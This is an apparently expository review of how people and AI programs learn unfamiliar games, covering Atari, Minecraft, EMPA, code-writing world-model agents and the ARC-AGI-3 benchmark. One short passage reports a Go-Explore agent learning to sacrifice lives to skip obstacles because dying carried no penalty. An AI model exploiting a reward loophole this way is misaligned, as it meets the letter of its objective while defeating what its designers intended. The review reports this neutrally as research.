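A trained DQN can't do this because it estimates only the ordinary score. Choosing the action with the lowest estimate would not produce the lowest score, since each estimate is of the score the program would get if it played well afterwards. A player with a world model can keep the model and change only the reward. But the list is a thought experiment, and Lake and colleagues did not test people or programs on it.

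Frostbite is also an imperfect example of sub-goals defeating a learner. As Lake and colleagues note, the game gives points for every white floe, so it rewards the sub-goals on the way to the igloo. Later results suggest that much of the original gap came from the details of the learning method. Blüml and colleagues tested a more recently trained DQN, a model-free program with no explicit sub-goals, which also had 200 million frames of experience. It averaged 5,431 points, more than the professional's average, although the test conditions were different.

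### What people bring to an unfamiliar game

A person starts Frostbite with several advantages over a DQN. People know about objects and agents, can imagine what a move will do, explore with some purpose, and can split the task into parts. Any of these could explain why the DQN lags behind, and researchers can't tell which from the scores alone. They have to add or remove one advantage at a time.

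Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, did this for people's prior knowledge. They built a game in which a figure has to fetch a key and take it to a door, while avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players got no instructions, and the only reward came at the door. The researchers then changed how the game looked while leaving its structure and the shortest solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version, with these average results:

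| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks in place of the key, door, dangers and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Confusing background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
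| Plain blocks everywhere, so that real objects don't stand out | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All information about objects hidden | 20 | 40 | About 27,000 |

People used familiar pictures to work out the order of the sub-goals. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of 120 did. Those players could still see a few blocks that stood out from the background and try them. When blocks covered every platform, players lost that clue too, and the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes. Dubey and colleagues conclude that people treat anything distinct as a possible sub-goal, and that this habit may matter more than knowing what a key is for.

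The altered versions might simply have been harder to see. To check this, the researchers trained a learning program on a smaller game with similar changes. The program received a bonus for reaching situations it could not yet predict. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and background did not significantly affect its performance. It needed nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network treats similar patterns the same way wherever they appear.

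Prior knowledge of how objects look explains only part of the gap between people and the program. In another small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program about 4 million. At the same rate of play, the 20 minutes people took to finish a larger game in which they could not recognise anything comes to roughly 60,000 key presses, far fewer than the program needed for the small one. These people still knew how gravity and arrow keys work and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also left people's knowledge of other agents for later work, so their experiment does not test whether anything like the utility calculus gives players an advantage.

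Prior knowledge can also mislead. In one game with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and missed rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Dubey and colleagues modelled their game on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that separates the other explanations better than Frostbite does. Each level has 24 rooms. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what the player must do to earn the first points: climb down a ladder, jump to a pole, jump to a platform, climb down another ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. The player then has to go back and open one of two doors. The game gives no points along the way to show that the player is on the right path, and the DQN scored 0 after 200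 million frames.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) isolates the effect of exploration by comparing two DQN learners, one of which received a bonus for reaching situations it had rarely seen. After 50 million frames, the learner with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the other had visited 2. The bonus gave the program something to learn from before it scored its first points, without providing any information about what a key was or how the game worked.

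A world model alone does not solve the problem. Researchers have tried planning methods that use the game's own software as a perfect world model, simulating the result of any move. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports that a standard method of this kind, which tries many sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones, scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge. The planner can simulate any sequence, but there are too many to try them all, and without early points it cannot tell which are promising.

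Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It returns to one of them, explores from there, and adds anything new. In a later phase, the program learns to repeat its best routes reliably even when the game behaves slightly unpredictably. This method averaged 43,763 points without special knowledge of the game. With some easily supplied knowledge, such as the figure's position and the keys it holds, the average rose to 666,474. The program uses this knowledge to determine which differences between situations matter, so standing in a doorway with the key counts as new progress.

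A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), beat the human world record of 1.2 million points. The researchers first had to repair the software, which treated a score above 1 million as a loss of 1 million points. One version of the program also learned to give up lives to get past obstacles quickly, because losing a life carried no penalty.

The most recent result, Mhammedi and Cohan's *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), uses an even simpler method to explore. The program runs 128 copies of the game at once. In each copy, it picks an action at random and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps. When a copy loses a life, the program restarts it from the position of the highest-scoring copy in its group. If several are tied, it chooses the one in the least familiar situation. Exploration failed when the researchers removed this preference.

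The program uses points and unfamiliarity to choose which positions to save, and the saved positions preserve its progress. Its moves remain random. After 400 million frames, the routes it found averaged 98,249 points. Programs that then learned from these routes averaged 196,312, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore without special knowledge and about 14,500 or less for three methods that rely on exploration bonuses.

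This is strong evidence that undirected exploration was the main obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge, but the method can return the game to any earlier position during training, which a person at a console cannot do. The final program plays without this help, though learning to do so took another 15 to 20 billion frames, or roughly eight to ten years of continuous play.

Evidence for the effect of dividing the task into sub-goals is less direct, because methods that do this usually change something else too. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the first room using five yes-or-no facts, which record whether the figure is at the right-hand door, whether it is at each of three ladders, and whether it has the key. A planner chooses the order of the sub-goals, and a learner practises the short stretches between them. Five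 such facts allow at most 32 combinations, which makes planning easy. But someone has already decided that ladders, doors and keys matter, which is much of what a new player has to work out. Dubey and colleagues' test with blocks everywhere is better evidence that sub-goals help people, because it made the sub-goals harder to spot without changing the solution.

### Final scores and years of practice

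In 2020, *Agent57* became the first program to score above the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set, including Montezuma's Revenge. It is model-free and receives bonuses for exploration. A separate component adjusts how it learns in each game, which *Learning to Play* calls a meta-controller. With enough experience, a program could therefore score this well without a world model or people's knowledge of objects.

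It had a great deal. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 1 billion and 90 billion frames beside those of a more efficient successor, MEME. At the other end of the scale is a test called Atari 100k, which allows a learner about two hours of play in each of 26 games. One of the newest learners for that test comes from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). These are the scores for the two games Alien and Amidar, with the two-hour learner's human reference scores in the last row:

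| Player | Experience of each game | Alien | Amidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour learner, 2026 | 1.85 hours | 1,205 | 292 |
| MEME | About 924 hours | 41,049 | 7,363 |
| Agent57 | About 4,600 hours | 3,094 | 330 |
| Agent57 | About 416,000 hours | 252,890 | 28,671 |
| Human reference | | 7,128 | 1,720 |

Agent57's longest training run is equivalent to about 47 years of nonstop play. After 4,600 hours it was still far below the human score in both games. MEME needed much less time, 924 hours, but that is nearly 500 times as long as the professional practised in the original DQN comparison.

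Researchers often express such results as human-normalised scores. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) gives the formula:

normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A score of 0 means no better than random play, and 1 means equal to the human player. The two-hour learner scores about 0.15 on Alien and 0.16 on Amidar. An average over many games can hide such low scores. A program that scores 5 on one game and 0.2 on four others averages 1.16, which is above the human level even though the program did worse than the human player in four of the five games. Alien and Amidar are two of the 26 games, so their scores show only that a gap remains in some games after two hours.

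### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft has a longer chain of sub-goals than either Atari game. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and use each item to obtain the next. Every attempt takes place in a new, randomly generated world, so a program can't memorise a route.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples or a specially designed series of lessons. It learns a world model that predicts the next situation, the reward and whether the game will continue. The part of the program that chooses actions trains on sequences of up to 16 steps generated by this model, while another part estimates the rewards that lie further ahead. During the real game, the program chooses actions using what it learned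 from these sequences, without planning ahead.

The world model also addresses the lack of reward. A program that learns only from points learns almost nothing until it scores, but it can learn from every frame if it also predicts what it will see. Hafner and colleagues tested this on 14 tasks by blocking different learning signals from shaping the program's internal description of the game. Performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct the frames, and much less on learning to predict reward and value.

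All of the DreamerV3 programs that Hafner and colleagues trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes, not counting the time they spent learning the game. To help the programs, the experimenters made blocks easier to break and gave a reward for each of 12 items on the way to the diamond. As with the floes in Frostbite, the reward marked out the sub-goals, but the program had to discover how to reach them. Although every program found a diamond at least once during training, *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the task only occasionally and suggests that the program may not remember enough over long periods.

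The next version, Dreamer 4, practises inside a world model that it learned from recordings of people playing. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes how a sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks towards a diamond. Because people supplied both the examples and the order of the tasks, Dreamer 4 is a poor test of whether a program can find the sub-goals itself, though it is a good test of whether one can learn useful behaviour inside a world model.

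### When the rules change

A high score after long practice does not show that a program understands a game well enough to cope with a change. Lake and colleagues predicted that changing the colours or goals of a game would ruin a trained network's performance. Blüml and colleagues tested the prediction about appearance, and also changed some of the rules. They ran programs trained on the original Atari games on altered versions, without further training. They chose most of the changes to make the games easier for people, or at least no harder.

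In one version of Frostbite, the ice floes are lined up and stay still, which removes the need to time the jumps:

| Player | Original game | Floes still and lined up |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,373 | 7,540 |
| DQN | 5,431 | 198 |
| i-DQN, a newer variant | 6,198 | 0 |
| Highest-scoring program that works with objects | 2,821 | 60 |
| Random play | 71 | 7.5 |

The human averages are imprecise, because as few as eight people played each game and their scores varied widely. But the programs' scores fell sharply when the floes stopped moving, which should have made the task easier. The programs had learned what to do when the floes moved as usual, and that knowledge was of little use when they stayed still.

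The same study shows that a program can play well by relying on the wrong cue. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle with the ball, so a program can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still after returning the ball. The DQN went from winning by an average of 19 points to losing by an average of 15, although the ball moved just as before.

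Changing a game's colours helps to separate the effect of knowing about objects from that of knowing the rules. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, Blüml and colleagues turned the paddle and ball red. A standard program's score fell from 391 to 4, while the score of a program that received only the outlines of objects barely changed, from 259 to 256. But programs of this second kind usually failed when the rules changed, as the Frostbite scores show. Describing the screen in terms of objects lets a program handle changes in appearance, but to form a new plan it must also know what the objects do.

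The comparison favours people in one respect, because they had 15 minutes to play each altered game and could learn from their mistakes, while the programs could not update what they had learned. People did not always adapt well either. With a different maze in Ms. Pac-Man, their average score fell from 997 to 674, though the DQN's fell from 4,232 to 602. A fairer test would let both people and programs learn during play and count how many moves they need. Tests of programs such as EMPA, which builds a model of each game's rules as it plays, and of later language models have come closer to this.

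## Agents that build a model of the game and plan in it

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, Planning Agent, learns most new games in about as many moves as a person. It works out a game's rules, simulates what would happen under them, and uses the simulation to choose its moves. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) describe the program and call its approach theory-based reinforcement learning. The "theory" is a set of rules about objects, agents and causes, precise enough to run as a program and modelled on the intuitive theories that people bring to an unfamiliar game. Tenenbaum, a co-author, had earlier used Frostbite to argue that the DQN lacked such theories.

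### Learning the rules

EMPA does not receive pixels. At each step it gets a list of the objects on the screen, their positions, and any events between objects that touch. It then has to find the rules that explain what it observes. It writes its candidate rules in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which Tom Schaul designed in 2013. A theory in this language, θ, has three parts:

- how each class of object moves on its own, for example at random, in a straight line, or towards or away from another class
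- what happens when objects of two classes touch, such as one pushing, destroying or picking up the other, sometimes only if the player holds a certain item
- when the player wins or loses, which in EMPA's theories always happens because no objects of some class are left

With only ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible theories. EMPA scores them with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | states, actions) ∝ P(states | θ, actions) × P(θ)

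Here each hypothesis is a theory of the game's rules instead of a goal. Every theory has the same prior, so the scores depend only on how well each one predicts the game. For collisions, a step has probability 1 − ε if the theory accounts for every event that happened and every event it predicted did happen, and a small probability ε otherwise. If ε is 0.01 and a box moves when the player walks into it, this collision favours "the player pushes boxes" over "boxes block the player" by 99 to 1.

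Movement, collisions and endings depend on different rules, so EMPA can score each part separately instead of going through every combination. When an event breaks a collision rule that EMPA has already learned, EMPA adds the smallest condition that would explain the exception, such as "the door opens only if the player has a key".

Learning the movement rules also involves a little goal inference. If a creature keeps stepping towards the player, a rule that it chases the player predicts those steps better than a rule that it wanders. This is a very simple form of inverse planning, because the creature can only chase or avoid something. EMPA does not infer how much the creature wants to catch the player or how much effort it would accept to do so.

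### Exploring and planning

EMPA assumes that all objects of a class behave the same way, so a single collision reveals most of what there is to learn about the two classes involved. It therefore sets a goal of producing each kind of contact it has not yet seen, even if this takes a long plan. When the player gains or loses an item, EMPA tries the player's contacts again, since a key might change what happens at a door. If it finds that it can remove objects of some class, it also tries to remove all of them, in case that wins the game.

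To plan, EMPA uses its most probable theory as a simulator and searches through imagined sequences of moves. The game itself rarely gives a reward, so EMPA calculates a value for each imagined state s:

V(s, θ) = R_G(s, θ) + R_SG(s, θ) + R_GG(s, θ)

R_G, the reward for goals, is effectively infinite for a win, minus infinity for a loss, and 0 otherwise. R_SG rewards sub-goals, which are steps towards the number of objects the goal requires. R_GG, the "goal gradient", rewards getting closer to the next sub-goal.

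Suppose the player wins by collecting every diamond. If n diamonds are left and the nearest is d squares away, the formulas for this goal reduce to R_SG = 100/n and R_GG = −d/n². With four diamonds left and the nearest 8 squares away, the value R_SG + R_GG is 25 − 0.5 = 24.5. Moving one step closer raises it to about 24.6. If the player picks up that diamond and the next is 9 squares away, the value rises to 33.3 − 1 = 32.3. The distance term rewards moving towards the nearest diamond, and the much larger sub-goal term makes each diamond worth taking even when the next one is further away.

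The search explores the most valuable state first and drops states in which nothing is new, such as those where every object is somewhere it has already been during that search. EMPA then carries out the plan, and plans again if its figure isn't where the simulation predicted or if a dangerous object nearby has moved unexpectedly.

### A game of Bait

In Bait, the player has to fetch a key and take it to an exit. Holes in the ground block the way and kill the player, but pushing a box into a hole fills it and uses up the box. The screen shows only coloured blocks, so nothing looks like a key or a hole. EMPA's method would lead it through the game roughly as follows:

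1. It waits 15 steps to see whether anything moves, then plans a route to an object it hasn't touched.
2. It touches a hole and dies. From then on, its theory says that holes destroy the player, and the planner avoids them.
3. It walks into a box, which moves. EMPA has never seen a box touch a hole, so this becomes a goal. It pushes the box into the hole, and both disappear.
4. The way to the key is now clear. Picking up the key changes what the player holds, so EMPA sets out to touch everything again.
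5. The exit did nothing before, but with the key it ends the level in a win.

On the next level, EMPA can plan the whole sequence of box, key and exit before it moves, even though the layout is different. It solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. A Double DQN, an improved version of the DQN, solved the first level as quickly as people did, but it took 250,000 steps to solve the first two and had not solved the others after 1 million.

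### Ninety games

Bait was one of 90 games in the test. Tsividis and colleagues started with 27 games, 17 from an existing competition and 10 of their own, and made the rest by changing the objects, their behaviour or the conditions for winning. The 300 human participants too saw only coloured blocks, so they couldn't use most of what they knew about how things look. They knew which keys they could press and that they should work out how each game worked. Each person played six games, so each game had 20 players.

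The researchers measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 0.005 = 0.005. One who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 0.000008 = 0.0000032, about 1/1,600 of the first player's score.

EMPA was between a tenth and ten times as efficient as people on 79 of the 90 games. It did better than people on about two-thirds of the games and worse on about a third. In one game, it never got past the first level. People were more than 100 times as efficient as the Double DQN on 67 games, more than 1,000 times as efficient on 45, and more than 10,000 times as efficient on 22. Rainbow, which combines several improvements to the DQN, did no better than the Double DQN on average.

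The comparison measures learning speed in moves rather than time. The games kept running while people thought, but paused while EMPA chose each move, and EMPA could spend up to 24 hours on a game. So the result shows that EMPA needs about as little experience as people do, but not that it thinks as quickly. Tsividis and colleagues also stress that the DQN programs were not designed to learn this fast. Most people finished within 1,000 moves, at which point the DQN programs were still exploring at random.

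EMPA also resembled people in taking short, direct routes to particular objects and touching deadly ones only a handful of times. The Double DQN usually touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them. People who had found a way to win tended to stick with it, but EMPA sometimes kept looking for others because it was not designed to assume that games usually have only one.

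The researchers removed parts of EMPA in turn to find out which ones mattered. In one set of tests, they replaced the search for new contacts with random moves, at first on every step and eventually on one step in ten. These versions failed badly in games where the player has to complete a sequence of actions, such as crossing a road full of cars, before it can discover how to win.

Five other versions kept EMPA's way of exploring but lacked part of the planner: the sub-goal reward, the distance reward, both rewards, the rule that drops familiar states, or all three. Each version won no levels in some games, and removing several parts hurt performance more than removing one. The weakened versions failed about as often as the Double DQN.

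All these versions could still learn rules, so EMPA's success depended on both its world model and the sub-goals that narrowed its planner's search. This agrees with the evidence from Montezuma's Revenge, where a standard planner scored zero even with a perfect simulator.

### What the designers supplied

EMPA started with so much knowledge that its results may show only how useful that knowledge is. The designers gave it a list of objects, identified the player's figure and the walls, and supplied 14 kinds of interaction, the form that every winning condition could take, and the formulas for sub-goals. Every game in the test was also a VGDL program, so the correct rules were nearly always among the theories that EMPA could consider. The Double DQN had to learn from the screen without any of this. The test does not show how a machine could acquire such knowledge.

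Tsividis and colleagues reply that they wanted to explain how people learn a game, and that people also start with knowledge, which comes from evolution, childhood and culture. Part of EMPA's head start also only saved computing time. For instance, EMPA could soon have identified walls by inference, because they are numerous and never move. The researchers don't claim that a machine needs built-in knowledge to learn this quickly. They leave open whether machines can acquire that knowledge "purely from experience" and whether the approach would work in environments that fit its rule language less closely.

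This is a good defence of EMPA as a model of human learning. The experiments with infants give some support for starting with objects and agents, though a fixed list of 14 interactions is harder to justify from them. The objection still stands for anyone who wants to build a machine that learns unfamiliar games, and much of the later work tries to reduce what designers have to supply.

### Rules written by a language model

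The special rule language was the first item to be dropped. In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had the language model GPT-4 write the rules in Python, a general programming language. GPT-4 writes one function that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward, and an ordinary planner uses them to choose the moves.

The program must reproduce every move recorded so far and imply that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. If it fails either requirement, GPT-4 receives the cases that went wrong and revises the code.

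The second requirement makes the program optimistic, which drives its exploration. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the program has never earned a reward or even touched the key. GPT-4 might write a reward function that gives a point for touching the key. That reward may not exist, but the program will get the key to try to earn it, then correct the code if there is no reward. This lets WorldCoder invent a useful sub-goal without a formula like EMPA's.

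In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built its model during the first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning needed more than 1 million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4 had probably read about Sokoban, which dates from 1982, but this knowledge was not enough by itself. A language model that chose the moves directly solved only about 15% of the basic levels. WorldCoder could not solve levels with five or more boxes because its planner was too weak to use the learned rules.

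TheoryCoder, a 2025 system, makes long plans easier by planning at two levels. At the upper level, it uses abstract actions such as "open the door", each with conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards. At the lower level, it uses a Python model of single moves to work out how to carry out each abstract action. But people had to write the abstract actions for each new kind of task.

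Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) removed that step in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*. Their version, TheoryCoder-2, uses a language model to write the abstract actions after seeing a few unrelated toy examples, such as an "eat" action that turns "not eaten" into "eaten". In a simple labyrinth, it created an action for moving onto a given square, then reused it in a maze and in Sokoban.

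Every system that Ahmed and colleagues tested could solve these easy tasks, and a language model that planned the moves directly used the least text. TheoryCoder-2's advantage appeared in harder tasks, some of which only it solved. Ahmed and colleagues measure efficiency by how much text the language model processes, so their figures are not comparable with EMPA's, which count moves.

A single program that contains all the rules becomes hard to write as games get more complicated. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, instead combine hundreds of small programs, each covering one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". Each program i gives a probability pᵢ for what happens next and has a weight wᵢ, which depends on how well it has predicted the game:

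P(next observation | history) ∝ p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × p₃^w₃ × …

Suppose the player presses left beside a wall. One program, with weight 1, gives a probability of 0.9 that the figure moves and 0.1 that it stays. Another program, about walls, has weight 2 and gives 0.2 for moving and 0.8 for staying. The products are 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 for moving and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for staying, so the combined model gives staying a probability of 0.064 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 64%. PoE-World deletes programs whose weights fall too low, so it can discard a mistaken rule without rewriting the rest.

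Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari games and on altered versions with more objects or a new layout. PPO is a widely used model-free method. The Pong scores are the average difference in points, and in Montezuma's Revenge 100 points means that the player got the first key:

| Program | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
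| PoE-World, up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, up to 3,000 steps | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost at Pong, and its planner was unreliable in Montezuma's Revenge. In a separate count, PoE-World reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 with the altered layout. The second result is more impressive because it had never seen a demonstration of that layout. WorldCoder's model of the same game had fewer than 100 lines of code, compared with more than 4,000 for PoE-World's, and it let the player's character fly around the map.

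PoE-World, however, started with a demonstration of less than a minute, which earned no points but showed how ladders, enemies and jumps work. Its score in Montezuma's Revenge therefore shows what a program can do with a good set of rules, but not that it could have found those rules by exploring on its own.

Other systems start from different information. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) builds its programs from recorded moves, using a search to choose which version of the code to improve. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a 2025 system by Lehrach and colleagues that turns the written rules of a game into a Python simulator. That system doesn't have to discover the rules, which is the hardest part of an unfamiliar game.

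| System | What it works out | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| EMPA | Rules in VGDL | Objects and events, the player's figure, the walls, the possible kinds of rule, formulas for sub-goals |
| WorldCoder | Rules and rewards in Python | Objects with named properties, a goal in words, a world that is fully visible and has no chance events |
| TheoryCoder-2 | Rules in Python and abstract actions | Objects with coordinates, a goal in words, toy examples, planners |
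| PoE-World | Hundreds of small rules in Python | An object detector adjusted by hand for each game, a demonstration, a reward function, a planner |
| Lehrach and colleagues' system | A simulator in Python | The rules of the game in words |

Systems that learn by playing still have trouble finding the objects. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested only two Atari games, partly because the object detector needed repairs for each one. In *Code World Model* (2026), a language model keeps track of a world in code, and a video model draws it as realistic images. A program that plays from the screen would have to do the reverse and get the objects from the image.

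### Playing without a written model

Language models can also play such games without writing a program for the rules. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models, language models trained to work through a problem in words before they answer, on 12 VGDL games. The models had no extra training on the games. They received the colours and positions of the objects as text, and could reread their earlier observations, moves and reasoning. The researchers compared the models with 32 people who had played the games in a brain scanner.

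The table below shows how far each player's discovery times, meaning the number of moves before the first win on a level, differed from people's. A distance of 0 would mean an identical spread of times. The last column gives the typical number of moves in a repeat win on the same level:

| Player | Distance from people's discovery times | Levels solved | Median moves for a repeat win |
|---|---|---|---|
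| People | | 75% | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 11% to 65% | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 64% | 34 |
| Double DQN | 3.07 | 28% | 189 |

Seven of the eight reasoning models were closer to people's discovery times than EMPA was, and the best of them solved about as many levels as EMPA. A program therefore does not need a hand-written rule language to discover rules at a human pace. This partly answers the objection to EMPA, since the models got their general knowledge of games from training rather than from a designer's list of possible rules. But nobody knows exactly what was in their training data, and the instructions in the main test described such games in general terms and gave hints about how to discover the rules.

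The models were less efficient once they had won. Some of the smaller ones repeated their first winning route exactly, detours included, even when a shorter one appeared in their written reasoning. EMPA could plan a new route with its simulator and needed almost as few moves as people. Games in which the player had several sub-goals or had to help others were harder for every program. In Lemmings, where the player must dig a tunnel so that a group of creatures can reach their exit, the reasoning models remained far behind people.

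## How AI caught up with people on unfamiliar games

The VGDL games resemble many older video games, and the reasoning models that played them had hints about how to discover the rules. ARC-AGI-3, a harder test released in March 2026, consists of new puzzle games without instructions. Every leading language model scored below 1% on it at launch. Within six months, one model finished nearly every level in fewer moves than the typical successful human player.

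### Games without instructions

The test comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet founded with Mike Knoop. The foundation's designers build each game by hand. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), players get no rules or stated goal. They must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then apply what they learn to harder levels.

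The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) leave out words, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys and flowers, so players can't tell what an object is for by looking at it. Dubey and colleagues removed the same clues when they replaced the key and the door with plain blocks. Players of ARC-AGI-3 can still use what they know about objects, simple geometry and basic physics, and the idea that some things pursue goals. Nothing changes until the player acts, because the designers wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes.

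The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine several things the player has learned. Except on some first levels, a program that moves at random should win a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. The Foundation tests companies' models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for an open competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

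The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Participants received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt at the game. When the Foundation says that humans score 100%, it means that some people can solve each game, but OpenAI later estimated from the logs that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

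### Scoring by moves

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how few moves a player needs compared with people. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who finished it by the number of moves they used and takes the middle one as the human baseline, or the slower of the middle two. The score for a finished level is then

level score = (human baseline / moves used)²

An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the weights run from 1 to 5. Suppose a model finishes three levels of such a game:

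| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Moves used | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 40 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 3.42 / 15, or 22.8%, for this game. A player who beats the baseline on a level gets a small bonus, but the game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 6 / 15, or 40%, here. The final result is the average score over all games.

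Because of the squaring, a model that finished every level in twice as many moves as the baseline would score only 25%. To limit the cost of testing, the Foundation also stops a model that has used five times the human median on a level. Even a win at that limit would earn about 4%, so a model with a total below 1% must have left at least three-quarters of the levels, by weight, unfinished. The models scored low mainly because they failed to solve the games, and extra moves explain little of the shortfall.

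As in the test of EMPA, the method compares experience and doesn't count thinking, so a model may reason at length before each move. People had a time limit, and their bonus depended on solving games, not on using fewer moves. Like the people, the models didn't know how the Foundation would score them, but they had less reason to hurry.

### Misunderstanding the game

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.10%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic also stayed below 1%, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%.

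ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 runs by the two models on the public games. The analysts wrote a winning strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to compare it with the models' step-by-step reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's reasoning is not visible in the normal test, so they studied the model in a separate mode that prompted it to describe how it understood the game.

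The most common failure was to notice what a move did without working out how it could be useful. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern shown in the corner. By the fourth step, Opus 4.7 knew which key turned the bucket, and by the sixth it had seen another key apply the paint. It never combined the two into a plan and scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for Breakout and spent its moves testing ideas that made sense only in Breakout. In other runs, models compared the games to Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. A slight resemblance on the screen led them to adopt a whole set of wrong rules, though knowledge of other games does help when a new game is similar.

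A model could win a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this mistake, but the second required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. A program that learns only from reward would have trouble here too, because winning the first level would reinforce the wrong theory along with the moves.

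ARC Prize found that the models behaved differently despite their similar scores. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory early and act on it even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 produced more theories, often including the right one, but had trouble committing to any. In a game where objects move in mirror image, it described the mirror effect correctly but kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

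The next model, Opus 4.8, reached 1.5% around the start of June. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as reading the games as objects and systems, whereas its predecessor had read them as pictures.

### What the model could remember

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The result puzzled the company because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the harness, the software around a language model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers.

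ARC Prize used the same simple harness for every model. It gave the model no tools and told it only that it was playing a game and should try to win. After each move, the harness kept the model's visible reply but discarded its private reasoning. The model could still see its earlier moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, including the model's early observations.

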